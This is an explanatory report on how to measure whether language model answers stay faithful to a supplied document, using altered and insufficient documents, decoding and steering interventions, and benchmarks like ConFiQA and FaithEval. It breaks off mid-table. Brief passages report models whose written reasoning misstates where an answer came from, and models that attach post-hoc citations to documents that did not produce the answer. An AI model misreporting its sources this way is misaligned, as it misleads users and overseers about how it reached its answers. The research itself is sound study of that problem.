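# Measuring whether language model answers stay faithful to a document, with a multiple-choice reading test as a control

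## Answering from a document: the problem and the two scores

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People often give a model a document and a question, and expect it to answer from the document. Researchers call an answer faithful if the document supports it. Faithfulness differs from factuality, which is whether the answer is true of the world. If the document is last year's price list, a faithful answer gives last year's price, which may no longer be correct.

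A model answering from a document always has a second source, the many facts it learned in training and can state without the document. These facts are called parametric knowledge because they are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) contrasts parametric knowledge with contextual knowledge, the passage supplied with the question, and describes an "ambiguous and opaque division of labour" between the two. The division rarely matters while the two agree, but it does matter when the document is newer than the training data, is private, or is the text the answer is supposed to follow.

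### Where the document ought to win

Many such documents reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A retriever searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to the question. The language model then receives the question and the passages as one input and writes an answer. The original system used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of up to 100 words. An operator can replace the collection when facts change, without retraining the model.

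The same experiments included Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the system still got 11.8% right. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since a system that can only copy from passages would score zero in those cases. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the passages. The rest presumably came from parametric knowledge, which is a problem for a reader who wants to trace every answer to a document.

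Replacing the collection also achieves little if the model ignores the new text. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA model a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two". This failure is harder to spot with private documents. A patient's file or a signed contract should not be in the training data, so a model that falls back on parametric knowledge can only supply what such documents usually contain.

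*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) named healthcare, finance and law as the fields where unsupported answers do the most harm. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, uses part of the FaithEval test and gives a reason from legal work: when the case materials are incomplete, the right reply is to say so.

An answer can be faithful to a document that is wrong. Web pages vary in credibility, as Ming and colleagues point out, and someone searching the open web may well prefer a model that disagrees with a bad page. Users want faithfulness once they have decided, for whatever reason, to treat the document as the final authority.

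### One question, two documents

This report uses an example from Goyal and Daumé (2026), *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, throughout. The question is who won the 1994 NCAA championship in American college basketball. The true document names the Arkansas Razorbacks. An altered document, otherwise much the same, names the Duke Blue Devils, which is false but plausible because Duke lost the final 76 to 72. A third possibility is an insufficient document, with the result removed.

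| Document supplied | Reply: Arkansas | Reply: Duke | Reply: the document does not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (Arkansas won) | faithful, and true | unfaithful, and false | abstains without need |
| Altered (Duke won) | unfaithful, though true | faithful, though false | abstains without need |
| Insufficient (no result) | unfaithful, though true | unfaithful, and false | abstains, as it should |

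With the true document, a reply of "Arkansas" doesn't show where the answer came from, because the document and the model's parametric knowledge both lead to it. With the altered document, the two lead to different answers, so much of the research on faithfulness uses deliberately wrong documents. The insufficient document tests whether a model answers when it should abstain. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 models and found that most tend to do this, partly by drawing on parametric knowledge.

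*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four open models answered from a document when it conflicted with what they remembered. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by present standards. On NQ-Swap, a collection of altered documents built with the method of Longpre and colleagues, 37% to 53% of replies contained only the document's answer and 33% to 47% contained only the remembered one, depending on the model. The rest contained both or neither. On MacNoise, another set of conflicting passages, 22% to 27% of replies contained only the document's answer, and roughly half contained only the remembered one.

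These rates can change with the wording of the prompt, even for the same model. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) held a false claim constant and changed only how firmly the prompt stated it. Qwen2.5-7B chose the false colour 90% of the time when the prompt used firm statements, such as that the grass is "definitely purple", but only 14% of the time when the prompt presented the claim as an unverified rumour. People who write altered documents for a test therefore also affect how hard the test is, perhaps without meaning to.

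### Ways to make a model more faithful

An intervention is any change someone makes to raise faithfulness. The easiest is to change the prompt. Ming and colleagues told their models to answer "using only the information provided in the context" and to reply "unknown" when the document was insufficient. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a less direct prompt, which presents the document as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's opinion. The basketball question becomes "According to the narrator, who won?", so a memorised fact no longer fully answers it.

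Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. *Context-DPO* (2024) pairs two replies to the same altered document, a faithful one that follows the document and a "stubborn" one that follows real-world facts. It then trains the model to prefer the faithful one. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones.

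Contrastive decoding leaves the model alone and changes how the answer comes out of it. At each step a model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a numerical score, called a logit. The version by Shi and colleagues, context-aware decoding, runs the model once with the document and once without, and combines the two scores:

new score = (1 + α) × (score with document) − α × (score without document)

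The number α sets the strength of the method, and at zero the model behaves as usual. Suppose, with invented figures, that Arkansas scores 5 and Duke 4 with the altered document, and 5 and 1 without it. The model ordinarily answers Arkansas. With α = 1, Arkansas gets 2 × 5 − 5 = 5 and Duke gets 2 × 4 − 1 = 7, so the answer changes to Duke. The method favors answers whose scores rise more when the document is present. On NQ-Swap, it raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's result from 9.6% to 37.7%.

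Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. In the simplest method that Goyal and Daumé tested, the experimenter averages the activations over examples that pair an altered document with the document's answer, does the same for examples that pair it with the remembered answer, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a steering vector, w. When the model answers, the experimenter adds a multiple of w to the activations h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αw. Goyal and Daumé's five steering methods raised the score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on altered documents from 0.35 to between 0.52 and 0.57. Lou and colleagues found that a vector of this kind can push a model towards the document or, with its sign reversed, towards memory.

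### Exact match and closed-book questions

Most of the percentages above come from comparing strings of text, usually by exact match. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test of more than 100,000 questions, defined exact match as the percentage of replies identical to an accepted answer after removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Later work also ignores capital letters. If the only accepted answer is "Arkansas Razorbacks", then "The Arkansas Razorbacks." passes and "Arkansas" fails.

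Exact match is easy to compute but harsh. People scored only 77.0% on *SQuAD*, mostly because they included or left out inessential words. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, read 150 replies that exact match had marked wrong and judged that only 62% really were. Of the others, 20 differed only in phrasing, 20 were good answers missing from the list of accepted ones, and 17 were replies to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article in question.

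This can distort measurements of faithfulness. Test prompts commonly ask for "just a few words", as the one in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* does, and an intervention that only shortens a model's replies could raise its exact-match score without making the model rely more on the document. Exact match also marks the reply "Duke, according to the document, although Arkansas actually won" as wrong, though many users would think it the best reply available. Lou and colleagues, who search the first 256 tokens of a reply for either answer, would classify it as "both".

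The other basic tool is the closed-book question, which the model must answer without a document. The name comes from exams, and Roberts and colleagues compare the model to a student who has to memorise the material. Closed-book questions have two uses here. One is to check, before an intervention, which facts the model knows. If a model never learned who won in 1994, the altered document doesn't conflict with anything it remembers, so the answer "Duke" is weak evidence that it favours documents over memory. For this reason, Lou and colleagues built their steering vector only from questions that the model could answer without a document, both in the original wording and in four paraphrases.

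Closed-book questions show whether a model still has its knowledge after an intervention. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they learn few facts. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, one such model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9%, compared with 34.7% for its ordinary counterpart. That drop was the project's goal, but it would be a serious loss to an operator who wanted a general assistant that also stays faithful to documents.

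### Why a second score

Interventions can also make correct answers wrong. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) describe a model that was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. It correctly answered Michael Gambon without a document, and did so again with ordinary decoding when given a document that named him. With the same document under context-aware decoding, it answered Richard Harris, the actor who had died. The formula above allows this error because it favours whatever the document makes more likely than before, and Gambon was already likely. Tao and Agrawal warn that an average over mixed questions can hide such losses if the model improves on other questions.

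The original results for context-aware decoding show the same thing on a larger scale, though only for some models. With FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, the method raised exact match on altered documents from 73.0% to 77.1%, but lowered it from 85.5% to 82.5% on the same kind of questions with unaltered documents. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's earlier training on those questions. This is plausible, since a smaller FLAN-T5 also scored lower on unaltered documents, while all six models from other families improved on both altered and unaltered documents. Even so, a test using only altered documents would have missed FLAN-T5's drop.

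The solution is to take a second measurement. Goyal and Daumé distinguish an intervention's efficacy, whether it changes what it should, from its specificity, whether it changes only that. To check specificity, the experimenter tests something the intervention should leave unchanged, both before and after the intervention. This control could be closed-book questions, school mathematics or, more relevant here, plain reading comprehension. One candidate for testing reading comprehension is MCTest, a set of multiple-choice questions about short fictional stories.

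The faithfulness score depends partly on reading skill. To answer "Duke", a model has to rely on the document for its answer and also find the right name there, and it can fail at either. Suppose an intervention raises the score on altered documents by ten points while the score on a reading test stays the same. Those two results could mean that the model has become more likely to rely on the document, that it has improved at one narrow kind of reading the control test does not cover, or only that its replies have become shorter.

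## What it means for an answer to be faithful to a document

Defining a faithful answer as one the document supports doesn't settle what counts as support, or whether an answer that matches the document must also have come from it. Researchers have therefore used several definitions, and an answer can meet one but fail another.

### Support

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree with it after adding "According to the document" to the front. The statement first has to make sense by itself, so a judge uses the question to expand the one-word reply "Duke" into "Duke won the 1994 NCAA championship", and reads a phrase such as "last year" relative to the date of the reply. The document has to support every claim in the reply.

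This expansion can be harder than it looks. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) discusses a reply about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The model attached two citations to the word "novel" and none to the answer, "three months". It is hard to judge whether a document supports "novel", because the claim is unclear.

Support depends only on the document and the answer, so a supported answer can be true or false. For example, if the altered document reads, in full, "Duke beat Arkansas in Charlotte to win the 1994 NCAA championship," it supports both the true answer that the game was played in Charlotte and the false answer that Duke won.

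| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The document supports it | "The final took place in Charlotte." | "Duke won the championship." |
| The document does not support it | "Arkansas won the championship." | "Kentucky won the championship." |

Answers in the left column pass a test of factuality, and those in the top row pass a test of faithfulness. The bottom row also includes statements that the document neither supports nor contradicts, such as the true statement that Nolan Richardson coached Arkansas. Under this definition, contradictions and extra facts are both unfaithful, though a lawyer checking a summary against a contract would probably worry more about a contradiction.

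Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, sorts claims in a similar way. A program compiles map and population data about a neighbourhood into a short brief, and a model answers questions about the place. Each claim in the reply gets one label for its source (the brief or the model's training) and another for its correctness. Support from the brief is not enough to settle the source label, which concerns where the claim came from.

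### Dependence

Wallat and colleagues give an example of why it matters where an answer comes from. Someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model replies "Berlin", which the document supports. But almost any model would have given the same answer without the document, or with one about Berlin's nightlife.

They therefore propose a stricter definition, under which a citation is faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They admit that this is abstract, but derive a consequence that a tester can check. If someone alters the relevant information in the document, the model should change its statement, or at least reach the same statement by another route, such as a different document or its own memory. A simpler version applies to the answer itself, which depends on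 the document if changing the relevant part of the document would change the answer. A tester can check this by altering the document.

The document can support the answer "Berlin" even if the model's answer doesn't depend on the document. An answer can also depend on the document without being supported by it. For example, a model might misread match reports and always name the loser when asked who won. If the tester swaps the two teams in the report, the model's answer changes too, which shows that it depends on the document, but the answer is wrong both times.

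Altering the document is an imperfect test of whether an answer depends on it, because the test shows what the model does with a different document. A model might take "Berlin" from the original page, but disregard an altered page that says Munich and answer "Berlin" from memory. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the original page played no part. Philosophers of causation call this pre-emption, where a backup cause would have produced the same result without the actual cause. An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the model could have answered from memory the first time, not that it did.

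Wallat and colleagues also ran an experiment on citations, using Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. They copied a few words from a statement in one of the model's answers, added them to a document that did not otherwise support the statement, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had previously marked as relevant but not cited. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, meaning that the model produces an answer first and then looks for a document that seems to fit.

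The 57% is probably too high as a general estimate. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, counting a citation only if it belonged to the same claim as before. The model moved its citation to the text containing the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. In one case, it correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker, then switched to a summary of an unrelated Batman episode after the researchers pasted four words into that summary. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did about as badly.

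Khan and Bhuyan added a control that the original experiment lacked by running the same documents without the planted words. The control undermined one of the original variants, which planted words in a document that the answer already cited for something else. The model still cited that document every time without the planted words, because the experimenters had chosen it for being cited. Even the more reliable variants mainly show that citations can point to the wrong source. The model may well have learned about Ledger from the right article and then cited the wrong one.

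### Answering and abstaining

A third definition looks at a pair of replies. Zhang and colleagues give the model the same question twice, once with a sufficient document and once with an insufficient one that differs, as far as possible, only in the missing evidence. The model is faithful if it answers correctly the first time and abstains the second. This leads to two error rates:

over-answering = share of insufficient documents to which the model gives any answer

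over-abstention = share of sufficient documents to which the model gives no answer

Zhang and colleagues classify an over-answer as "leakage" if it is correct even though the evidence has been removed, such as "Arkansas" from a match report with no result. The amount of leakage roughly measures how much parametric knowledge gets into the answers. It misses wrong answers that come from parametric knowledge, and it includes lucky guesses.

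The pairing prevents a model from passing by always answering or always abstaining, but a model could still pass without depending on what the document states. For example, it could check whether the match report names a winner and, if so, reply with the winner it remembers. This model would correctly answer "Arkansas" when given the true report and abstain when the result is missing, but it would still answer "Arkansas" when given the Duke report. Catching this requires altered documents as well as insufficient ones, and PFaithBench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built on their definition, includes both.

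### Hard cases

Many correct answers are not stated in any single sentence of the document. *Context Faithfulness*, a post on the Important Works blog, gives the example of a text that places John in a park and the park in Chicago. Most readers would agree that, according to the text, John is in Chicago. They would agree less readily if the conclusion took six steps of inference, or if one step were only likely. Rashkin and colleagues' definition relies on readers' judgment, so a tester has to decide how many readers must agree before an answer counts as supported.

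Arithmetic raises a similar problem. If the true document gives the score as 76 to 72, it supports the reply that Arkansas won by four points, although the number four doesn't appear in it. A reply of "six points" has no support, but the model may have relied entirely on the document and subtracted badly. Altering the document wouldn't separate bad subtraction from a failure to rely on the document very well, because a model that subtracts badly would give a different but still wrong answer when the score changed. Perez avoids the problem by having a program calculate every density and ratio in advance, so a tester can compare the numbers in a reply directly with those in the brief.

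Background knowledge is harder to deal with, because it is itself parametric knowledge. Suppose the document names the champions only as "the Razorbacks" and the model answers "Arkansas". That answer depends on knowing which university's team is called the Razorbacks. Nearly everyone would accept it, and a model barred from using such knowledge could hardly read at all. But a basketball fan may know equally well that Nolan Richardson coached the team, and a document that never mentions a coach doesn't support that. A reasonable rule is that a model may use background knowledge to interpret what the document contains, but not to add facts to it. People could still disagree about whether a document that places the final in Charlotte supports the claim that it took place in North Carolina.

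Some documents contradict themselves. If the headline names Duke and the last paragraph names Arkansas, the text supports both answers. Logical entailment can't decide between them, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. For such cases, *Thomson* uses a part of the FaithEval test that requires the model to report the conflict instead of picking a side. This seems right, since "the document names both" is the only reply that every reader could accept. Zhang and colleagues' definition doesn't cover contradictions, because it assumes that the evidence is either present or missing. Contradictions also allow a model's memory to determine which of the supported answers it gives. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models that received conflicting passages preferred the one that matched their memory.

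Finally, a reply can be fully supported by the document without answering the question. If asked who won a final, a model might reply that it took place in Charlotte. The document supports this, and the reply would change if the document named another city, so it passes for both support and dependence. It fails Zhang and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to give the correct answer when the evidence is there. Training a model only to make supported statements could lead it to quote safe but irrelevant sentences.

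### The faithfulness of a model's reasoning

Researchers also use "faithful" for a different property. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is called faithful if it is what actually led to the answer. A model given the Duke document might write that it remembers Arkansas winning and will disregard the document, then answer "Arkansas". If that account is accurate, the reasoning is faithful but the answer is unfaithful to the document. Another model, given the true document, might write that it found Arkansas there when it had really relied on memory. The document supports that answer, but the reasoning is unfaithful because it misdescribes how the model reached it.

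*RFEval* (2026) tests this second property by inserting reasoning that argues for a wrong answer. A model that then gives the wrong answer counts as faithful, or "faithfully wrong", because it followed its stated reasoning. Across combinations of models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and this kind of faithfulness was 0.09, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero after accounting for differences between models and between tasks. Khan and Bhuyan also distinguish faithfulness within the reasoning from faithfulness to the evidence, since a search agent can describe its search accurately and still credit the wrong passage. Dependence is the document-based definition closest to this property, because both concern what causes the answer, but for dependence the cause is the document rather than the written reasoning.

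### Should a model follow a wrong document?

All these definitions treat the document as the authority, for good reasons. The document may be private or newer than the model's training data. Perez adds that a model's knowledge of places is a summary of its training text, so it is out of date from the start. Errors are also easier to fix when the model follows the document. If every wrong answer comes from a wrong document, correcting the document corrects the answer, but if a model sometimes contradicts its documents, it is hard to find out which ones.

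The case against is also strong, especially when a search engine chooses the documents. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, point to misinformation, deliberate deception and plain mistakes, and argue that a model should weigh the document against its own knowledge. They call this situated faithfulness. The name is a little misleading, because what they want to maximise is the truth of the answer. They test each question with a correct document and with a wrong one, and average the results:

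situated faithfulness = (accuracy with correct documents + accuracy with wrong documents) ÷ 2

They argue that accuracy with wrong documents can't exceed closed-book accuracy, because a wrong document can't help a model answer a question it could not have answered alone. A model that gets 60% of questions right without a document can therefore average at most (100 + 60) ÷ 2 = 80% across correct and wrong documents. A model that reads perfectly and always follows the document gets 100% with correct documents and 0% with wrong ones, for a score of 50%. The two ideals conflict. An ordinary altered-document test marks the document's answer as correct, so a model with ideal situated faithfulness would fail every question whose true answer it knew.

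Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) made an early attempt to measure how models make this choice in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They changed the answers in the documents by different amounts, multiplying doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifting years by up to a century, and altering names slightly (Bob Green to Rob Greene) or absurdly (Bob Green to Blob Lawnface). The table shows what six models of the time did when only their own answer or only the document's was right.

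| Model | Kept its own correct answer | Took the document's wrong answer | Took the document's correct answer over its own wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

When only the model's own answer was right, the remaining replies gave neither answer. When only the document's answer was right, the remaining replies also include the 4% to 7% in which a model kept its own wrong answer. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents about equally often, but GPT-4o accepted wrong ones nearly twice as often. This suggests that a model can be more sceptical of wrong documents without trusting right ones much less. The models were also less likely to accept an answer the further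 it was from the truth, and less likely to accept any document when they were confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues note that the dataset contains far more errors than ordinary retrieval would produce, so these rates should not be expected in everyday use.

Newer models do not seem less likely by default to repeat a false statement from a document. In May 2026 Jeripity Venkata gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, one sentence containing a false answer, followed by the question. Claude repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from *ClashEval*, partly because the test included obscure facts that the models may never have learned. But even on the best-known third of the facts, four of the five models repeated the false answer at least 94% of the time. When the models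 answered from memory before seeing the sentence, Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, found similar compliance in a different task. They had models write prose from short data records, some true and some false, about Czech and Slovak subjects. Texts from false records scored only 0.05 points lower than texts from true ones on a five-point faithfulness scale. Another language model, which agreed well with human annotators, judged the texts. A poorly chosen judge would have made the gap look larger.

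Whether such compliance does harm depends on the document. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) supplied common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a standard retrieval setup was right only 15.0% of the time. In a milder test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they altered documents in several ways, such as by swapping names or dates. Accuracy was 63.0%, and rose to 73.5% when they told the model to use the document but override it where it conflicted with established facts.

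Gemini got only 44.7% of the same questions right with no document, so the altered documents helped it. This violates the limit that Huang and colleagues set on accuracy with wrong documents, probably because a document with one false name still contains many true details, from which a model can sometimes work out the right answer. "Wrong document" is therefore a looser category than the formula suggests, and a model that rejects a false name may still be relying on the rest of the document.

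The dispute depends largely on whether a model can tell a false document from a new one, since both contradict what it remembers. Wu and colleagues tried using the model's confidence to decide. They compared the probability it gave its answer with and without the document, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also rejected more correct documents. The method is weakest where a model is confident but out of date, as it might be about who holds an office after an election. An operator who keeps documents current therefore has good reason to require the model to follow them, while a service that reads the open web has more to gain from letting the model judge what it reads.

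The choice between strict obedience and situated faithfulness also affects how one evaluates an intervention. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that earlier methods for raising faithfulness reduced errors from relying too much on the model's memory, but increased errors from accepting flawed documents uncritically. That increase is a harmful side effect if the goal is situated faithfulness, but would hardly count as error if the goal is strict obedience.

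Even a model that strictly obeys its prompt must be told which part to obey, because a prompt may contain conflicting sources. Perez had a user assert something false that the brief contradicted, and wanted the model to side with the brief. A model that deferred to everything in its prompt would have had no way to choose between the two. Among 16 configurations of open models, resistance to the false claim varied more with a model's family and generation than with its size.

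The instruction can settle these questions, and models respond strongly to it. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to answer only from the document, they followed the false sentence almost every time. When the prompt included the same kind of false sentence but told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. "Duke" is the right reply under the first instruction but the wrong one under the second. Claude's 99.1% came from a prompt containing only the sentence and the question, so it describes what the model does by default. Whether that rate counts as success or failure depends on what the model should have done.

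## Scoring answers by altering the document or removing its evidence

Most tests of faithfulness use altered or insufficient documents, but they differ in how they edit the documents and how they count the replies.

### Swapping one name for another

Longpre and colleagues use a simple method called entity substitution. They start with a question whose answer is a person, place, date or similar, and a passage that contains the answer. They replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity of the same type, as in the altered basketball report, and leave the rest of the text unchanged. NQ-Swap applies this method to passages from Natural Questions. A program can do the swapping, so making even thousands of items takes little work.

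The tester then counts how many replies give the document's answer and how many give the remembered one. Longpre and colleagues combine the two counts in a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = remembered ÷ (remembered + document)

Suppose a model reads 100 altered documents and gives the document's answer 50 times, the remembered answer 30 times and some other reply 20 times. The ratio leaves out the 20 other replies, so it is 30 ÷ (30 + 50) = 37.5%. A lower ratio means that when the model gives one of the two answers, it more often gives the document's.

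The ratio excludes the 20 other replies, which could be abstentions, wrong names from elsewhere in the passage, or good answers in a form the tester forgot to list. A model that gave the document's answer 5 times, the remembered answer 3 times and something else 92 times would also have a ratio of 37.5%, despite being too unreliable to use.

The memorisation ratio can be misleading. *Context-DPO* tested Llama-3-8B on altered documents, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that combined a direct instruction with the narrator wording from *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*. The new prompt lowered the ratio from 55.3% to 48.2%, even though the model gave the document's answer less often, in 32.7% of replies instead of 35.8%. The ratio fell because remembered answers dropped even more, from 44.3% to 30.3%. Replies that counted as neither rose from 19.9% to 37.0%.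 Anyone who publishes the ratio should also publish the shares of document answers and remembered answers.

### ConFiQA and its stricter counting

The Llama-3 figures come from ConFiQA, a benchmark that *Context-DPO* introduced. ConFiQA is built from single facts instead of existing passages. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples, such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). To make it likely that models had memorized the facts, *Context-DPO* took subjects from the most-visited Wikipedia pages of 2016 to 2023, which gave 30,295 triples about 5,042 people, places and other things.

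GPT-4 then wrote a description of each subject that included the true fact. After that, the builders replaced the answer, along with its aliases and grammatical variants, with a false one of the same type. They worked in this order because a model asked to write about a false fact may leave it out or contradict it.

ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions. Each question in the QA set depends on one fact, which the document alters. Questions in the MR (multi-hop reasoning) set need a chain of two to four facts, one of them altered. In the MC (multi-conflicts) set, every fact in the chain is altered. One MC document gives Bobby Moore, the English footballer, American citizenship and makes Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, the American head of state. The question is who leads the country where Moore holds citizenship. The document's answer is Komšić, and the true one is Charles III.

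The table shows how Llama-2-13B and GPT-4o, both now old, did on the three sets. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting the other two kinds of reply.

| Model and set | Document's answer | Remembered answer | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, QA | 55.3% | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, MR | 43.0% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 43.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, MC | 35.3% | 28.0% | 36.7% | 44.2% |
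| GPT-4o, QA | 12.1% | 56.7% | 31.2% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o, MR | 8.1% | 48.6% | 43.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o, MC | 1.6% | 30.3% | 68.1% | 94.8% |

Llama-2-13B gave the remembered answer about as often on MC as on QA, but it gave the document's answer much less often and much more often gave neither. It probably lost track of the longer chains, which is a failure of reading skill. Yet its memorisation ratio rose by ten points, as if it relied more on memory. GPT-4o's ratio of 94.8% was calculated from less than a third of its replies.

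Some "neither" replies may combine the document with the model's memory. For example, a model could use the document's claim that Moore is American but name the real leader of the United States, who is neither Komšić nor Charles III.

ConFiQA uses stricter definitions than earlier work. Its main measure, Pc, is the share of replies that give the document's answer or an alias of it, without denying it or naming the original answer. Po is the share that name the original answer or an alias of it. ConFiQA also reports exact match.

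The rule about denials is necessary because many scoring programs search the reply for a name. If a model replies "It wasn't Duke, whatever the document says", the program finds "Duke" and records that the model followed the document, even though it rejected the document's answer. The error would favour wordy models, which are more likely to mention an answer to reject it.

The strict rule also counts a reply such as "The document says Duke, but Arkansas won" under Po, as if the model had ignored the document. Some of GPT-4o's replies may have been of this kind. *Context-DPO* concludes that models become less faithful as they grow larger and more advanced, and the table seems to support this. But in Jeripity Venkata's 2026 tests, several much newer models nearly always repeated a false sentence, which makes a general trend doubtful, although a single sentence is easier to follow than a ConFiQA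 document.

Exact match barely measured reliance on the document. With an ordinary prompt, most models scored below 1% because they answered in full sentences. When Llama-2-7B received the combined prompt, its exact-match score on the QA set rose from 0.5% to 54.7%, mostly because its replies were shorter, while Pc rose from 61.5% to 77.3%.

### FaithEval's three kinds of bad document

Ming and colleagues built FaithEval, a set of about 4,900 questions, to cover three problems a document can have, including a false answer.

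In the unanswerable task (2,400 questions), the document is on the right subject but lacks the evidence needed to answer, so the model should reply "unknown". One question is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or took transit in 2009, and the document has figures for both groups only for 2015. In the inconsistent task (1,500 questions), the model receives the original passage followed by an edited copy that supports another answer, and should reply "conflict". The passages in one pair give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. The counterfactual task (1,000 questions) uses multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Each document contains several paragraphs of argument for a wrong option, for example that a branch floats on water because wood is magnetic, and the model should choose that option.

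GPT-4o wrote the new documents, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, checked that each one supported the intended answer and no other. The human checks that followed differed by task. Three paid workers judged each inconsistent item, and the majority decided. On the unanswerable items, paid workers agreed more than 98% of the time. For the counterfactual task, Ming and colleagues used a program that looks for the answer's wording in the document. According to an appendix, 68.9% of the documents passed, and the models' results on those documents show the same pattern as their results on the whole set. People answered 95% of a sample of these questions correctly, so the documents seem clear enough.

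The first results cover 18 models released by September 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a document, but chose the counterfactual document's answer only 47.5% of the time. It scored 93.2% on spotting contradictions. On unanswerable questions, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 62.1%. Phi-3-medium, a small model from Microsoft, scored 7.4%, though it had answered 75.8% of the same questions when given the original passages.

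The rankings also varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o came second on inconsistent documents but seventeenth on counterfactual ones, while Phi-3-mini came last on inconsistent documents but first on counterfactual ones. A model that accepts whatever it reads would get results like Phi-3-mini's, because it would repeat a document's false claims and miss contradictions between passages. Adding the three scores together, as Ming and colleagues do in their overview, therefore hides the differences between tasks, which are what a user most needs to know.

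Their scoring is also generous. A reply counts as correct if it mentions the right answer anywhere. A looser version of the unanswerable score counts any reply containing "no information", "unclear" or even "not" as an abstention, so "Duke did not win, Arkansas did" would pass. The looser rule changed the score by less than one point for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Phi-3-medium it raised the score from 7.4% to 25.3%, and it is hard to know how many of the extra replies were real abstentions.

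The same problem affects a test in which Ming and colleagues told models to answer briefly and then explain their reasoning step by step. Scores on the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks rose, with the best model reaching 71.8% on unanswerable questions. A longer reply has more chances to include an accepted word, which may explain the gain. Reasoning may also have helped, though the explanation came after the answer.

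Developers still use FaithEval. *Thomson*, from August 2026, includes its unanswerable and inconsistent tasks but not its counterfactual one. It groups them under "Factuality" with four other tests, including SimpleQA Verified, in which the model answers factual questions without a document. A model's average over such a group could rise because the model knew more, even if it treated documents the same way.

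### One question with and without its evidence

FaithEval's scores are totals, so they don't show whether a model that abstained on an edited passage could have answered the same question from the original. PFaithBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, pairs each question with one document that has enough information to answer it and one that doesn't, and scores the two replies together. It has 3,344 questions in four subsets.

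| Subset | Questions | Sufficient document | How the builders removed the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
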